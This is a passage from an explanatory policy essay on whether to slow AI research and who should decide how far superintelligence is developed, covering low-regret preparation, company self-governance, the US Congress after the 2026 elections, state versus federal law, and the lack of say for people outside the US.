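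In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its harms. They recommend preparing for it now by giving the government more information about automated research and developing ways to verify agreements. If AI research passed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest work to safety or to wider use of existing models. This is the easiest position to defend on present evidence, because most of the preparation would be useful even if the danger proved small. Its weakness is that the government might have only months to act after the threshold was crossed.

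### Who should decide?

Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. At the moment AI companies decide this. They choose how to measure it, hold the data and judge when their own safeguards are good enough. Any decision will need their evidence because nobody else knows the models as well, but they also profit from continuing development. Technical experts can judge whether a monitor works, but a chief scientist has no more authority than anyone else to decide how much danger to accept in return for faster medical progress.

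Elected legislatures are the obvious alternative, with a public agency to do the testing. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But the Democrats will have only 56 of the 100 senators and at least 259 of the 435 representatives, well short of the two-thirds needed in each house to override a veto by Trump. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. States may act sooner, so it matters a good deal whether a federal law sets a minimum standard, as Amodei wants, or overrides state laws.

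Even a good American law would give most of the people affected by a superintelligence no say in whether it is built. Someone in Lagos or Jakarta would live with the consequences of one built in California but has no vote there. Decisions that are easy to reverse need fewer people's consent, so a company can reasonably decide by itself to hold back a model for six weeks, and a national legislature can set limits for the companies under its laws. But no company or country has a good claim to decide alone to build something that nobody could control afterwards.
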